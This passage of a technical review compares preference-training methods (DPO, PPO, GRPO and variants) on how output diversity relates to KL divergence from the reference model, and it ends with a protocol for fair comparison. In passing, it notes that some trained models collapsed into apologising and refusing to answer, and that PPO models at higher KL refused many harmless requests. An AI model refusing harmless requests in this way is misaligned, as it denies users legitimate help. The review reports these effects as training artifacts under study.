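QEMPO's outputs were more diverse than the baseline's on all four models, including on the measure of diversity in meaning. Their quality was also higher, although for the two largest models the difference was within the variation between runs. The gain in diversity held for all five values of λ that Pan and colleagues tried on the smallest Qwen model. But they used only one β for the baseline, so DPO with a larger β might have matched QEMPO's diversity.

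They report no KL, and here theory is little help in guessing it. QEMPO's exact optimum has a higher KL than the tilted distribution with the same reward. Its offline loss also has no reference term:

loss = −E[ log σ( (1/λ) log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) ) ]

But training started from the reference model and made one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so the models may not have come near that optimum. Their KL could have been higher or lower than the baseline's.

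Pan and colleagues say Soft Preference Learning did poorly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model because it treats entropy and cross-entropy separately. That explanation is doubtful, because QEMPO-KL separates them in exactly the same way and still scored 39.7 for diversity and 7.31 for quality on the same model. Collecting terms in QEMPO-KL's offline loss gives the Soft Preference Learning loss, and the settings in the paper correspond to β = 0.01 and α = 0.014. The different results probably come from different settings.

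Pan and colleagues also built an online version and used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 mathematics problems. This version penalises variance in the log-probabilities of sampled responses, which pushes the responses towards equal probability. At first, entropy grew so much that the reward collapsed, because the model could reduce its loss by making wrong answers more random. They then applied the penalty only to correct responses, which stabilised training, but their proofs no longer apply to the new objective.

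The resulting models solved about as many problems as the baseline with a single attempt and more with many attempts, especially on harder datasets. Single-attempt success is the average reward on this task, so the comparison nearly matches reward. But it doesn't match KL, so the extra variety could have come from the models moving further from the reference or from a baseline that was further from the frontier.

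## Experiments on PPO and related methods that measure KL and diversity

Like the DPO studies, studies of PPO and related methods measure diversity, and several vary the KL penalty, but they seldom report the KL divergence that each model reached. Most of the evidence therefore relates diversity to the penalty coefficient β, which is only a rough guide to KL.

### How much diversity PPO loses

Kirk and colleagues made the best-known measurements. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and ran PPO from the fine-tuned model with β = 0.05. They froze the first 80% of the layers to save compute.

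Measured on 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, the PPO model's per-input diversity was far below the SFT model's on both EAD and Sentence-BERT distance. NLI diversity did not differ meaningfully between the two. But with GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's summaries beat the human-written ones more often than the SFT model's did.

The gap in across-input diversity was much smaller. On EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, best-of-16 was as diverse across inputs as the SFT model or slightly more so, and it had a higher win rate than PPO. Because best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO, Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model can't by itself explain PPO's loss of across-input diversity. A difference in KL might explain it. The KL divergence of best-of-16 from the distribution it samples from is at most 1.84 nats, whereas PPO's KL has no such limit. Extra randomness is unlikely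 to explain best-of-16's diversity, because its candidates were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which normally reduces variety.

They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, lost almost all of its per-input diversity:

| Measure | Per-input: SFT | Per-input: PPO | Across-input: SFT | Across-input: PPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|
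| EAD | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| NLI | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about one sixteenth, or 0.06, so this model wrote nearly the same summary every time for a given post. NLI diversity also fell, as expected when summaries are similar enough to imply one another. However, the model's summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's, so a study that sampled one response per prompt would have found no loss of diversity.

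These results come from short summaries and may not carry over to longer text. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences when they tried the same measures on models trained to follow instructions. They suspect that the measures work poorly on long answers, and they note that PPO models tend to write longer ones.

### A heavier penalty with less diversity

Kirk and colleagues tested PPO with KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. As β rose, per-input diversity fell and the summaries generally got worse. If PPO lost diversity by moving away from the SFT model, a heavier KL penalty should have preserved more diversity.

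This is hard to reconcile with the optimum of PPO's objective. If the rewards of the SFT model's responses to a prompt are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal model's KL from the SFT model is about s²/(2β²). With s = 1, that is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.5 nats at β = 1. The optimal model at β = 1 would then be very close to the SFT model and about as diverse. Unless the rewards varied much more than this, the models trained with heavy KL penalties must have ended up far from their optimum.

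Poor optimisation is a plausible reason. PPO is sensitive to its settings. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports sweeps over training settings in which the loss diverged in 37% of PPO runs and reward increased in only 15%. A large β also makes training noisier, because PPO estimates the penalty from individual responses and multiplies that estimate by β. The lower quality at high β doesn't identify the cause, because quality would be lower both in a failed run and in a successful run held close to the SFT model.

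Measured KL would help explain the sweep, but Kirk and colleagues plot its diversity results only against β, and their KL curve covers only the main run, at β = 0.05. If the least diverse models had a high KL, PPO had failed to enforce the penalty, and the sweep would fit the usual view that models lose diversity as they move away from the reference. If those models had a low KL, they must have moved towards summaries that were already likely under the SFT model, so that cross-entropy and entropy fell together.

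Low KL can't explain collapse onto a single string, because that collapse requires a large KL. If the SFT model's most likely summary of a post had a probability of e⁻³⁰, a model that always wrote the same summary of that post would incur a KL penalty of at least 30 points of reward at β = 1. A low-KL model could still repeat the same content in different words.

A heavy penalty may also favour shorter summaries, which would affect the diversity scores. The error bars show variation across posts, not training runs, so one or two bad runs could have produced much of the trend. The sweep is good evidence that raising β in PPO doesn't reliably preserve diversity, but weak evidence about how KL itself affects diversity.

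### Experiments in which a penalty preserved diversity

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with PPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0.075. The heavier KL penalty gave more diverse answers and a lower reward, as Kirk and colleagues had expected. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1 also increased diversity, but by less.

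The two findings can both be right. Kirk and colleagues tested no β values between 0.05 and 0.5, so diversity could rise with β at first and then fall once the penalty is large enough to disrupt training. The increase from 0.05 to 0.075 is also small, and neither study reports how much the KL changed.

The main purpose of Sun and colleagues' paper was to recover diversity by adding a second reward to PPO. A small network tries to predict the model's internal state after the next token, and the model earns a bonus in proportion to the prediction error. The bonus shrinks as the network learns, so a choice that the model makes often becomes less rewarding. Only tokens other than the model's most likely choice can earn it. The table gives their results for Reddit summarisation, with 10 summaries per post:

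| Model | EAD: SFT, PPO, with bonus | Sentence-BERT distance: SFT, PPO, with bonus | Reward: PPO, with bonus |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemma-2B | 0.844, 0.735, 0.779 | 0.462, 0.298, 0.328 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.826, 0.660, 0.682 | 0.456, 0.240, 0.252 | 2.02, 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.830, 0.687, 0.748 | 0.450, 0.303, 0.315 | 1.14, 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.823, 0.744, 0.788 | 0.435, 0.334, 0.345 | 3.33, 3.49 |

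PPO reduced diversity on all four models, which confirms Kirk and colleagues' main result on newer models. The bonus for unlikely tokens recovered some of the lost diversity without lowering the reward, but mostly in wording. Depending on the model, it restored between 13% and 55% of the lost EAD but only 6% to 18% of the lost Sentence-BERT distance. The pattern was similar for Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions. The bonus raised its EAD slightly above the SFT model's, but its Sentence-BERT distance was still 0.27, compared with 0.32 for the SFT model. This is perhaps not surprising, because rewarding unlikely tokens is an easy way to get more paraphrases.

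The comparison holds β fixed but doesn't match KL. The bonus rewards the model for choosing less likely tokens, so it may well have moved the model further from the reference. If so, some of the extra diversity came from the higher KL, and PPO with the bonus wouldn't necessarily be more diverse than ordinary PPO at the same KL.

SuperHF, the method in Mukobi and colleagues' paper, gives a cleaner test of the KL penalty than PPO does. The language model writes a batch of responses to a prompt, typically 16, and a reward model picks the best. The language model then takes one supervised training step on that response, with a KL penalty. Repeating this is close to imitating best-of-16 many times, with each round starting from the model that the previous one produced. Without some restraint, the selection compounds and nothing limits the KL.

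LLaMA-7B was trained twice, with only the penalty changed. With no penalty, the model reached the highest reward, but its answers became very similar. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's. In a sweep of coefficients from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied answers when training began from an instruction-tuned model.

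This is fairly strong evidence that a KL penalty can prevent collapse, but the evidence doesn't apply directly to PPO, partly because SuperHF's penalty is the forward KL to the reference, which preserves variety more directly than PPO's reverse KL.

Mukobi and colleagues also used a different diversity measure from Kirk and colleagues' main one. They scored the overlap in wording between pairs of responses drawn from the same dataset of prompts, which apparently measures across-input diversity. The collapse they describe fits this, since some of their models apologised and refused to answer, claimed to belong to a technology company's support team, or added irrelevant platitudes to every response. A penalty that removes such stock phrases may do little to increase the variety of sixteen answers to one prompt.

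### When a checker gives the reward

Much recent work on policy-gradient methods such as GRPO uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct instead of from a preference model. The checker rewards all correct answers equally, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, whereas with a preference model it favours the good answers that score highest. If a model trained with RLVR gives less varied correct answers to a given problem, the cause must therefore be the training process and not the optimum it aims for.

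*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark that makes this loss easy to measure. It covers five kinds of problem with several correct solutions each, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits. Its checker identifies whether an answer is correct and which solution it is, so two wordings of the same solution count as one. The diversity score is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Unlike the number of distinct solutions found, this score doesn't rise just because the model is right more often.

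For the small language model Qwen2.5-3B, training reduced this score in 14 of 15 comparisons, across GRPO and two related methods on all five tasks. In one task, the model had to write a Python function that returns a factor of each of four numbers. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, that number fell to as few as 22.

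D'Aliberti and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. When the model samples one solution slightly more often than others, training reinforces it more often, which makes it even more likely. Once a solution is rare, it hardly ever appears in the samples, so training is very unlikely to make it common again. The same loop could explain why some models that GX-Chen and colleagues trained to print 1 or 2 settled on the answer that was less likely under the starting model.

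To break the loop, they stored one correct example of each solution the model had found and trained on these examples with equal weight. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding this replay to Dr. GRPO raised the average diversity score from 0.004 to 0.372 and the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 34 percentage points, so greater diversity didn't have to reduce correctness. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training on correct answers, since replay processes more examples than the baseline.

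They then tested whether a KL penalty could preserve diversity as well as replay. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a range of values of β, using the starting model as the reference, and averaged the results over the three tasks on which that model's diversity was measurable. A larger β preserved more diversity but lowered the success rate within eight attempts. On average, replay solved more problems at the same diversity, but the penalty did better on the Python and ingredient tasks because the starting model already gave varied solutions to them. Unlike replay, which can preserve any solution that turns up during training, a penalty can preserve only the variety that the starting model has.

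At the exact optimum, this trade-off between diversity and correctness wouldn't exist, because β doesn't affect the relative proportions of the correct answers. In practice, the penalty also has to counteract the feedback loop. It lowers the score of any solution that has become much more likely than it was under the reference, which helps solutions that are sampled less often. But it also helps wrong answers that have become less likely, which probably explains the loss of correctness.

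The theory describes one problem at a time, and ModeBench tests models on problems they did not train on, so some loss of diversity could also come from how the training generalises. The diversity score needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the averages before and after training can also cover somewhat different problems. Neither effect seems likely to explain a fall so consistent across tasks and methods.

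### Different entropy at the same penalty

GRPO can be modified to keep more entropy without changing β. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCo* that GRPO's correct answers to mathematics problems shifted towards those the base model was already likely to give. They attribute this to the update, in which a common response gets more total weight because it appears many times among the samples, and a token gets a larger update once it has become more probable.

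ReCo corrects for both. It gives a response less weight the more probable its tokens are on average. It also replaces GRPO's token weight, p/p_old, with p(1 − p)/(p_old(1 − p_old)), where p is the token's current probability and p_old its probability when the model wrote the response. The new weight becomes small as p approaches 1, so training does less to reinforce tokens the model is already nearly certain of.

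On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average token entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.041 with GRPO and to 0.164 with ReCo after 580 training steps, although both used β = 0.001. Averaged over five benchmarks, ReCo solved 68.9% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 65.8% for GRPO and 63.5% for the untrained model. With few attempts, ReCo and GRPO did about equally well.

Some of the extra entropy reflected real differences between solutions. In a larger model, 95% of ReCo's responses to a problem had distinct openings at the end of training, compared with 66% for GRPO. On one geometry problem, all eight GRPO solutions used the same theorem, while ReCo's eight used that theorem, a rearranged version of it, and coordinates. Such examples are easy to cherry-pick, and different openings can lead to the same argument, so the success rate within 64 attempts is better evidence that the variety was useful.

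The comparison shows that two methods with the same β can differ fourfold in entropy, but their KL from the reference is unknown, so it can't be treated as a matched-KL comparison. Park and colleagues report that the KL values of the two methods stayed on a similar scale, but the final values are only 0.00001 nats for ReCo and 0.00003 for GRPO. If these were KL per token from the starting model, token entropy could not have changed by as much as 0.1 nats, yet it fell by more than 0.4 with both methods. The values probably measure how far the model moved in a single update.

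The drift towards answers that were already likely under the base model is still a reason to be wary of KL as a sign of diversity. When a model concentrates on such answers, its cross-entropy with the base model and its entropy both fall. KL is the difference between the two, so it can stay modest while most of the variety disappears. ReCo keeps more of the unlikely correct answers, which raises both cross-entropy and entropy, so its KL could be higher or lower than GRPO's, or the same.

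### What KL indicates within one method

A very small KL guarantees that most diversity has survived, for any method. Pinsker's inequality limits how much an event's probability can differ between two distributions with a given KL. Applied to pairs of independent answers, it implies that the chance of two answers to a prompt differing in meaning can change by at most the square root of the KL. At 0.01 nats, that is 10 percentage points, so if two answers from the reference model differ 60% of the time, two from the trained model must differ at least 50% of the time.

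The guarantee weakens quickly as KL grows. At 0.25 nats the chance could change by 50 percentage points, and from 1 nat upwards there is no limit. The PPO runs in the original DPO paper range from 3 to 12 nats. In that range, experiments are needed to determine whether a lower KL means more diversity, even when every model comes from the same method.

The experiments give some support for using KL in this way, but only with the rest of the training procedure fixed. A heavier penalty went with more variety in SuperHF, in Sun and colleagues' PPO runs and, on average, on ModeBench. Kirk and colleagues' sweep is the exception, possibly because KL did not change with β as expected. ReCo's results suggest that GRPO and its variants should not be treated as the same method, since changing the weights in the update had a large effect on entropy at the same β. The support is also stronger for checkers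 than for preference models, where the penalty must limit both the feedback loop and the narrowing needed to maximize the reward.

Gao and colleagues compared PPO runs with different KL penalty strengths (β) by plotting gold score against KL. Plotting per-input diversity against KL instead would directly test whether KL is enough to predict diversity within PPO. If the curves for different values of β coincided, a researcher could compare the diversity of two PPO runs from their KL alone. Otherwise, the researcher would have to measure diversity even when comparing two PPO runs.

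## Experiments on online and offline sampling and on the choice of checkpoint

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of their training responses, so comparing them can't show which difference affects diversity. Running DPO's loss on fresh samples from the model being trained separates the two. The choice of checkpoint also matters, because KL and diversity change throughout a run.

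### Why offline training can't bound KL

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap between online and offline methods through coverage, which is how well the training responses represent what the trained model might write. They assume that the training responses come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that no model that training could produce makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. Local coverage requires this only of models within a certain KL of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee getting close to the optimum, whereas online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage. Global coverage is a demanding condition for a language model. If the reference gives some string a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, C could be as large as e²⁰⁰, which would make the guarantee useless.

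Their counterexample has three responses, one of which the reference never generates. In a numerical version, the reference generates the first two equally often and both earn the same reward, so the optimum is the reference itself. A model that generates each of them 45.25% of the time and the third 9.5% of the time has the same DPO loss as the optimum, because the loss only compares the first two, but its KL is infinite. A real language model gives every string some probability, so the KL would be finite but could still be large. If the third response had a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, the KL would be about 19 nats.

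As in the earlier four-answer example, this kind of leak can raise or lower entropy. If the 9.5% spreads evenly over a million garbled strings, entropy rises from 0.69 to about 2.3 nats, and these strings make the model look more diverse.

In online training, a KL penalty bounds the optimal policy's KL from the reference. The reference has a KL of zero, so the optimum's penalised reward must be at least the reference's average reward. If rewards lie between −R and R, the optimum's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its KL is at most 2R/β. This bound is loose (40 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.05), and it applies to a trained policy only if that policy's penalised reward is at least as high as the reference's.

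Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it on the current model's own responses. These responses need no reward labels. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens:

| Model | DPO: KL, win rate | HyPO: KL, win rate |
|--|--|--|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.9, 42.2% | 27.1, 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 69.0, 44.4% | 49.0, 50.5% |

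The online penalty reduced KL and improved the summaries, although DPO with a larger β might also have had a lower KL. The experiment didn't measure diversity. The DPO figures are very high for such short texts, since 69 nats over 53 tokens is at least 1.3 nats per token.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* gives an example of probability shifting to bad outputs. The model had to answer requests such as "make it warmer" with a pair of coordinates in a strict format. At β = 0.1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model always used the right format when trained with GRPO and never did when trained with DPO. The paper's explanation is that DPO's fixed pairs did not penalise these malformed outputs, whereas GRPO gave every malformed sample the lowest reward. Raising β to strengthen the KL penalty did not reliably fix the problem, since DPO's success rate was 69%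 at β = 0.5 but 10% at β = 1.

Online sampling should therefore make KL easier to control, but it doesn't necessarily preserve diversity. It also creates the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues described, in which common answers become more common.

### Importance-sampled DPO

A cheaper option is to keep the offline pairs but reweight them to resemble online ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from an approximation of DPO's loss near the reference. If ρ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, then

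loss ≈ log 2 − (β/2) E[ρ] + (β²/8) E[ρ²]

The second term rewards a larger margin, and the third limits it. When the pairs come from the current model, the gradient of the third term is proportional to the gradient of KL, so the term acts as a KL penalty. But when the pairs come from the reference model, this holds only while the current model is close to the reference. Once the current model is further away, the third term can lower the probability of both winners and losers, shifting that probability to responses outside the data.

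Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] · [ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ]

In theory, averaging over the reference's pairs with these weights gives the same result as averaging over the current model's pairs. In practice, a few very large weights would dominate the average, so w is capped.

The IS-DPO experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Reddit summarisation for two epochs with three seeds, and a gold reward model for the labels and the evaluation. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the regularised variants did best after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as KL rose. IS-DPO levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats without that decline. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO reached a higher KL than the other methods and had a higher win rate, so it doesn't simply hold the model closer to the reference.

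IS-DPO probably isn't a close imitation of online DPO, though. At a KL of 30 nats, the log of the exact weight would average 60 for pairs that the trained model writes, but the best-performing cap limited it to 1. Nguyen and colleagues explain more convincingly that, as training goes on, the model makes most of the offline responses less likely, so their weights shrink and the updates fade out, much as if training had stopped early. They report no diversity scores, and the outputs of a model that stops at 30 nats could be more or less varied than those of an online one at the same KL.

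### The same loss with different samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the copy of the model that generates the training responses with the current model. Offline DPO never replaces the copy, online DPO replaces it at every step, and semi-online DPO replaces it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained a model with GRPO. A checker scored answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests.

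| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on user requests (AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge) |
|--|--|--|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Fresh samples made a large difference and the choice of loss made a small one, as He and colleagues found for reward–KL frontiers. On the mathematics problems, replacing the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as replacing it at every step, so the samples didn't have to be perfectly fresh.

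Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked the average entropy of the next-token distribution. On the mathematics task it fell sharply with GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO, so the collapse isn't specific to policy-gradient losses such as PPO's and GRPO's. It stayed level with offline DPO, but this doesn't show that offline training preserves diversity, because the researchers measured entropy on the training responses, which in the offline run came from the starting model. A model can have high entropy on another model's text and still have very low entropy on its own. The researchers acknowledge that offline DPO may have lost entropy that this measurement missed.

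In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference model along with the trained model, so their penalty did not hold them near the starting point, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. GRPO used a β of 0.001 and the DPO runs used 0.1. On user requests, where entropy collapsed less, all the DPO runs had a fixed reference and the same β, which makes the comparison between them fairer. The paper reports no KL for either task, so even its online runs don't show how much entropy each loss keeps at a given KL.

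Switching to online samples can also change how varied the training data are. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) notes that popular offline datasets collect responses from many models, while responses from a single model often begin the same way. A model trained offline on such a dataset might therefore give more diverse outputs because of its data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that when the winning responses are fixed and only the losing ones are sampled online, DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The variety of the winning responses should then largely determine the variety of the model's outputs.

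### Slightly stale samples in online training

Online methods often make several updates on each batch of responses, so the samples are slightly out of date by the later updates. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) compared this practice with exact on-policy training, in which every update uses fresh responses. Exact on-policy training had lower KL and higher entropy throughout, even though only the other run had an entropy bonus. The lower KL could account for the higher entropy, so this result isn't evidence of an advantage at matched KL.

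Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that reusing samples for more updates doesn't always reduce entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and made one, two or four updates per batch. GRPO, like PPO, ignores further gains for a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion since sampling, called the clipping threshold and usually 20%. At 20%, entropy fell, and it fell faster with more updates per batch. When they raised the threshold to 28%, entropy rose instead, again faster with more updates. The choice of clipping threshold can therefore determine whether an online method appears prone to entropy collapse.

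Results also differ on whether online training moves a model further from its reference. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the solutions closest in KL to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) reports that, after the same number of updates, on-policy runs had moved further from the reference than runs on fixed reference samples. Both kinds of run followed the same curve of performance against KL, unlike in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The number of updates is therefore a poor substitute for measured KL.

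### An analogy from distillation

In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (October 2026), Zucchet and Linderman varied the source of samples and the direction of KL independently. In distillation, a small student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Either model can generate the training text, and the loss can be forward or reverse KL, which makes four combinations. They ran all four on mathematics problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and three sizes of teacher, then measured the student's entropy on its own answers.

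Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. Training on its own text gave slightly higher entropy, but the direction of KL had two to three times as large an effect. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

Distillation is only an analogy for preference training. The student has a fixed teacher that supplies a full set of probabilities at every token, whereas PPO gets a score for a finished response. Distillation also has no reward, so it lacks the feedback loop that can narrow a model's outputs in online reinforcement learning. Still, the result makes it less likely that online sampling by itself reduces entropy. It also fits Ji and colleagues' argument that PPO and DPO differ in diversity because they approach the optimum by minimizing KL divergence in opposite directions.

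### How KL, quality and entropy change during a run

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tracks quality during offline training. Its experiments used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, seven values of β, and Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with those in the dataset at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of one epoch.

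For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a small β usually did best after only 25% of the epoch. After that, KL kept rising while the summaries got worse. The smallest model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO generally had lower KL than DPO at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in win rate. Correcting for response length changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not remove the decline.

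Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of preference pairs that a model ranked correctly predicted win rate well, so researchers have to sample from the checkpoints to find the best one. KL may predict where win rate peaks better than β does. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang et al.) found that win rate peaked at the same KL for a range of offline losses, although each loss needed a different β to reach it.

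Entropy can also fall early in online training. In Jin and colleagues' standard GRPO runs, it quickly dropped to a low level, while accuracy on a set of competition problems rose sharply and then levelled off. Responses were less varied when entropy was lower. Entropy also fell more on mathematics prompts, the kind used in training, than on other prompts, so the size of the measured drop depends on the choice of test prompts.

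The gain in accuracy didn't require the loss of entropy. With an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value, entropy dropped, recovered and then stayed near that value. Accuracy on the competition problems kept improving and ended higher than without the bonus. Two checkpoints with similar rewards can therefore differ greatly in entropy, as ReCo and GRPO did at the same β.

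These studies don't include comparable curves for offline DPO or for PPO with a preference reward, with entropy measured on the model's own responses at each checkpoint.

### How the choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains two models from the same reference model, each with a different method, and saves four checkpoints of each. Diversity is the Vendi score of 16 responses per prompt.

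| Share of training | Online method: KL, reward, diversity | Offline method: KL, reward, diversity |
|--|--|--|
| 25% | 3, 0.55, 11 | 6, 0.64, 9 |
| 50% | 6, 0.63, 10 | 18, 0.60, 5 |
| 75% | 10, 0.68, 8 | 30, 0.54, 3 |
| 100% | 14, 0.71, 6 | 40, 0.49, 2 |

Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by their reward on held-out prompts. In the experiments here, this rule selects the online method's last checkpoint and the offline method's first, so the offline method looks more diverse, with a score of 9 against the online method's 6. Song and colleagues' summarisation results come from models at the end of one epoch. Comparing the last checkpoints here reverses the ranking, with diversity scores of 6 for the online method and 2 for the offline one. At a matched KL divergence of 6 nats, the online method is slightly more diverse, with 10 against 9, and the rewards are nearly equal.

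Even comparing methods at a target KL can be misleading if the checkpoints are too far apart. With a target of 10 nats, the nearest offline checkpoint is at 6 nats. The offline method appears more diverse, with a diversity of 9 against 8, but its KL is 4 nats lower. Linear interpolation between the offline checkpoints at 6 and 18 nats gives a diversity of about 7.7 at 10 nats, so the online method is again slightly more diverse.

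### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start every method from the same SFT model and keep that model as the fixed reference. Use one reward model to label DPO's pairs, score PPO's samples and pick the best-of-n winners.
2. Train with PPO, offline DPO and online DPO. The two DPO runs show the effect of fresh samples, and online DPO against PPO shows the effect of the rest of the algorithm. Draw the offline pairs from the reference model, so that the variety of a mixed dataset doesn't affect the result.
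3. Run several values of β and at least three seeds per method. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping on the gold score, but nobody should assume the same of diversity.
4. Save checkpoints by KL, for example at every additional nat, and not only at fixed fractions of training. Offline runs need the most checkpoints in the first quarter of an epoch.
5. Use the same held-out prompts for every model and draw 16 responses to each at temperature 1, without discarding unlikely tokens. Estimate KL and diversity from these same responses, since a different temperature would give a distribution with a different KL.
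6. Use one KL estimator throughout and report error bars. If the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of 8 nats, 256 responses give a standard error of 0.5 nats, which is too large for matching models to within a nat.
7. Report response lengths and KL per token alongside KL over whole responses. Repeat the diversity measurements on responses of similar length.
8. Plot entropy, semantic diversity and reward against KL for each method, and read off the differences at several KLs that all the methods reached. Best-of-n can join the comparison only at the lowest KLs. Resample the prompts to get error bars for the differences, and show each training seed separately, because variation between prompts says nothing about whether a second run would give the same ranking.

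## Comparisons of finished models trained without matching KL

Researchers often compare one finished checkpoint per method, each at whatever KL its training reached. This shows which of those models gives more varied answers, but not whether the method or the KL caused the difference. Often the training data or the order of the training stages differs as well.

### PPO and DPO from the same supervised model

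Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, removed one of these differences by starting every method from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B. They trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mix of ordinary instructions and safety-related prompts. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and has no reference model. For each test prompt they drew 16 responses, and these are the Sentence-BERT distances at a temperature of 1:

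| Test prompts | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Instructions like those in training | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.216 | 0.260 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.308 |
| Sequential instructions | 0.211 | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| Reddit summaries | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.362 | 0.346 | 0.375 |
| Average | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.264 | 0.240 | 0.289 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced diversity. This is true on average, but PPO's average diversity is only 1% below the SFT model's, and PPO was more diverse than the SFT model on the first two of the four prompt sets. PPO was also more diverse than DPO on three of the four.

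The models' KLs were probably far apart. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep its KL below 6, because at higher KLs the model began to refuse many harmless requests. They report no KL for the other methods. DPO trained for five epochs at β = 0.1, and Song and colleagues' DPO models reached 45 and 69 nats on short summaries, so this DPO model could easily have moved several times as far from the SFT model as PPO did. If DPO training had stopped at a KL of 6, the model might have been at least as diverse as the PPO model. The average diversity gap of 0.015 is too small to rule that out.

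Length is another possible explanation. An AI judge rated 62% of PPO's answers to the first set of prompts as at least as concise as the reference answers, but only 43% of DPO's. The embedding of a long answer blends many points, which may make long answers to the same prompt look more alike.

The methods look similar on the paper's overall diversity score, which ranges only from 0.459 to 0.485 on the first set of prompts. Janiak and colleagues describe this score as the average of Sentence-BERT distance, NLI diversity and EAD. But at a temperature of 1, the printed scores match the average of Sentence-BERT distance and EAD alone, with one exception that looks like a misprint. For the Reddit summaries, they instead match 1 minus that average, so PPO's summaries have the highest overall score although they were the least diverse on both measures.

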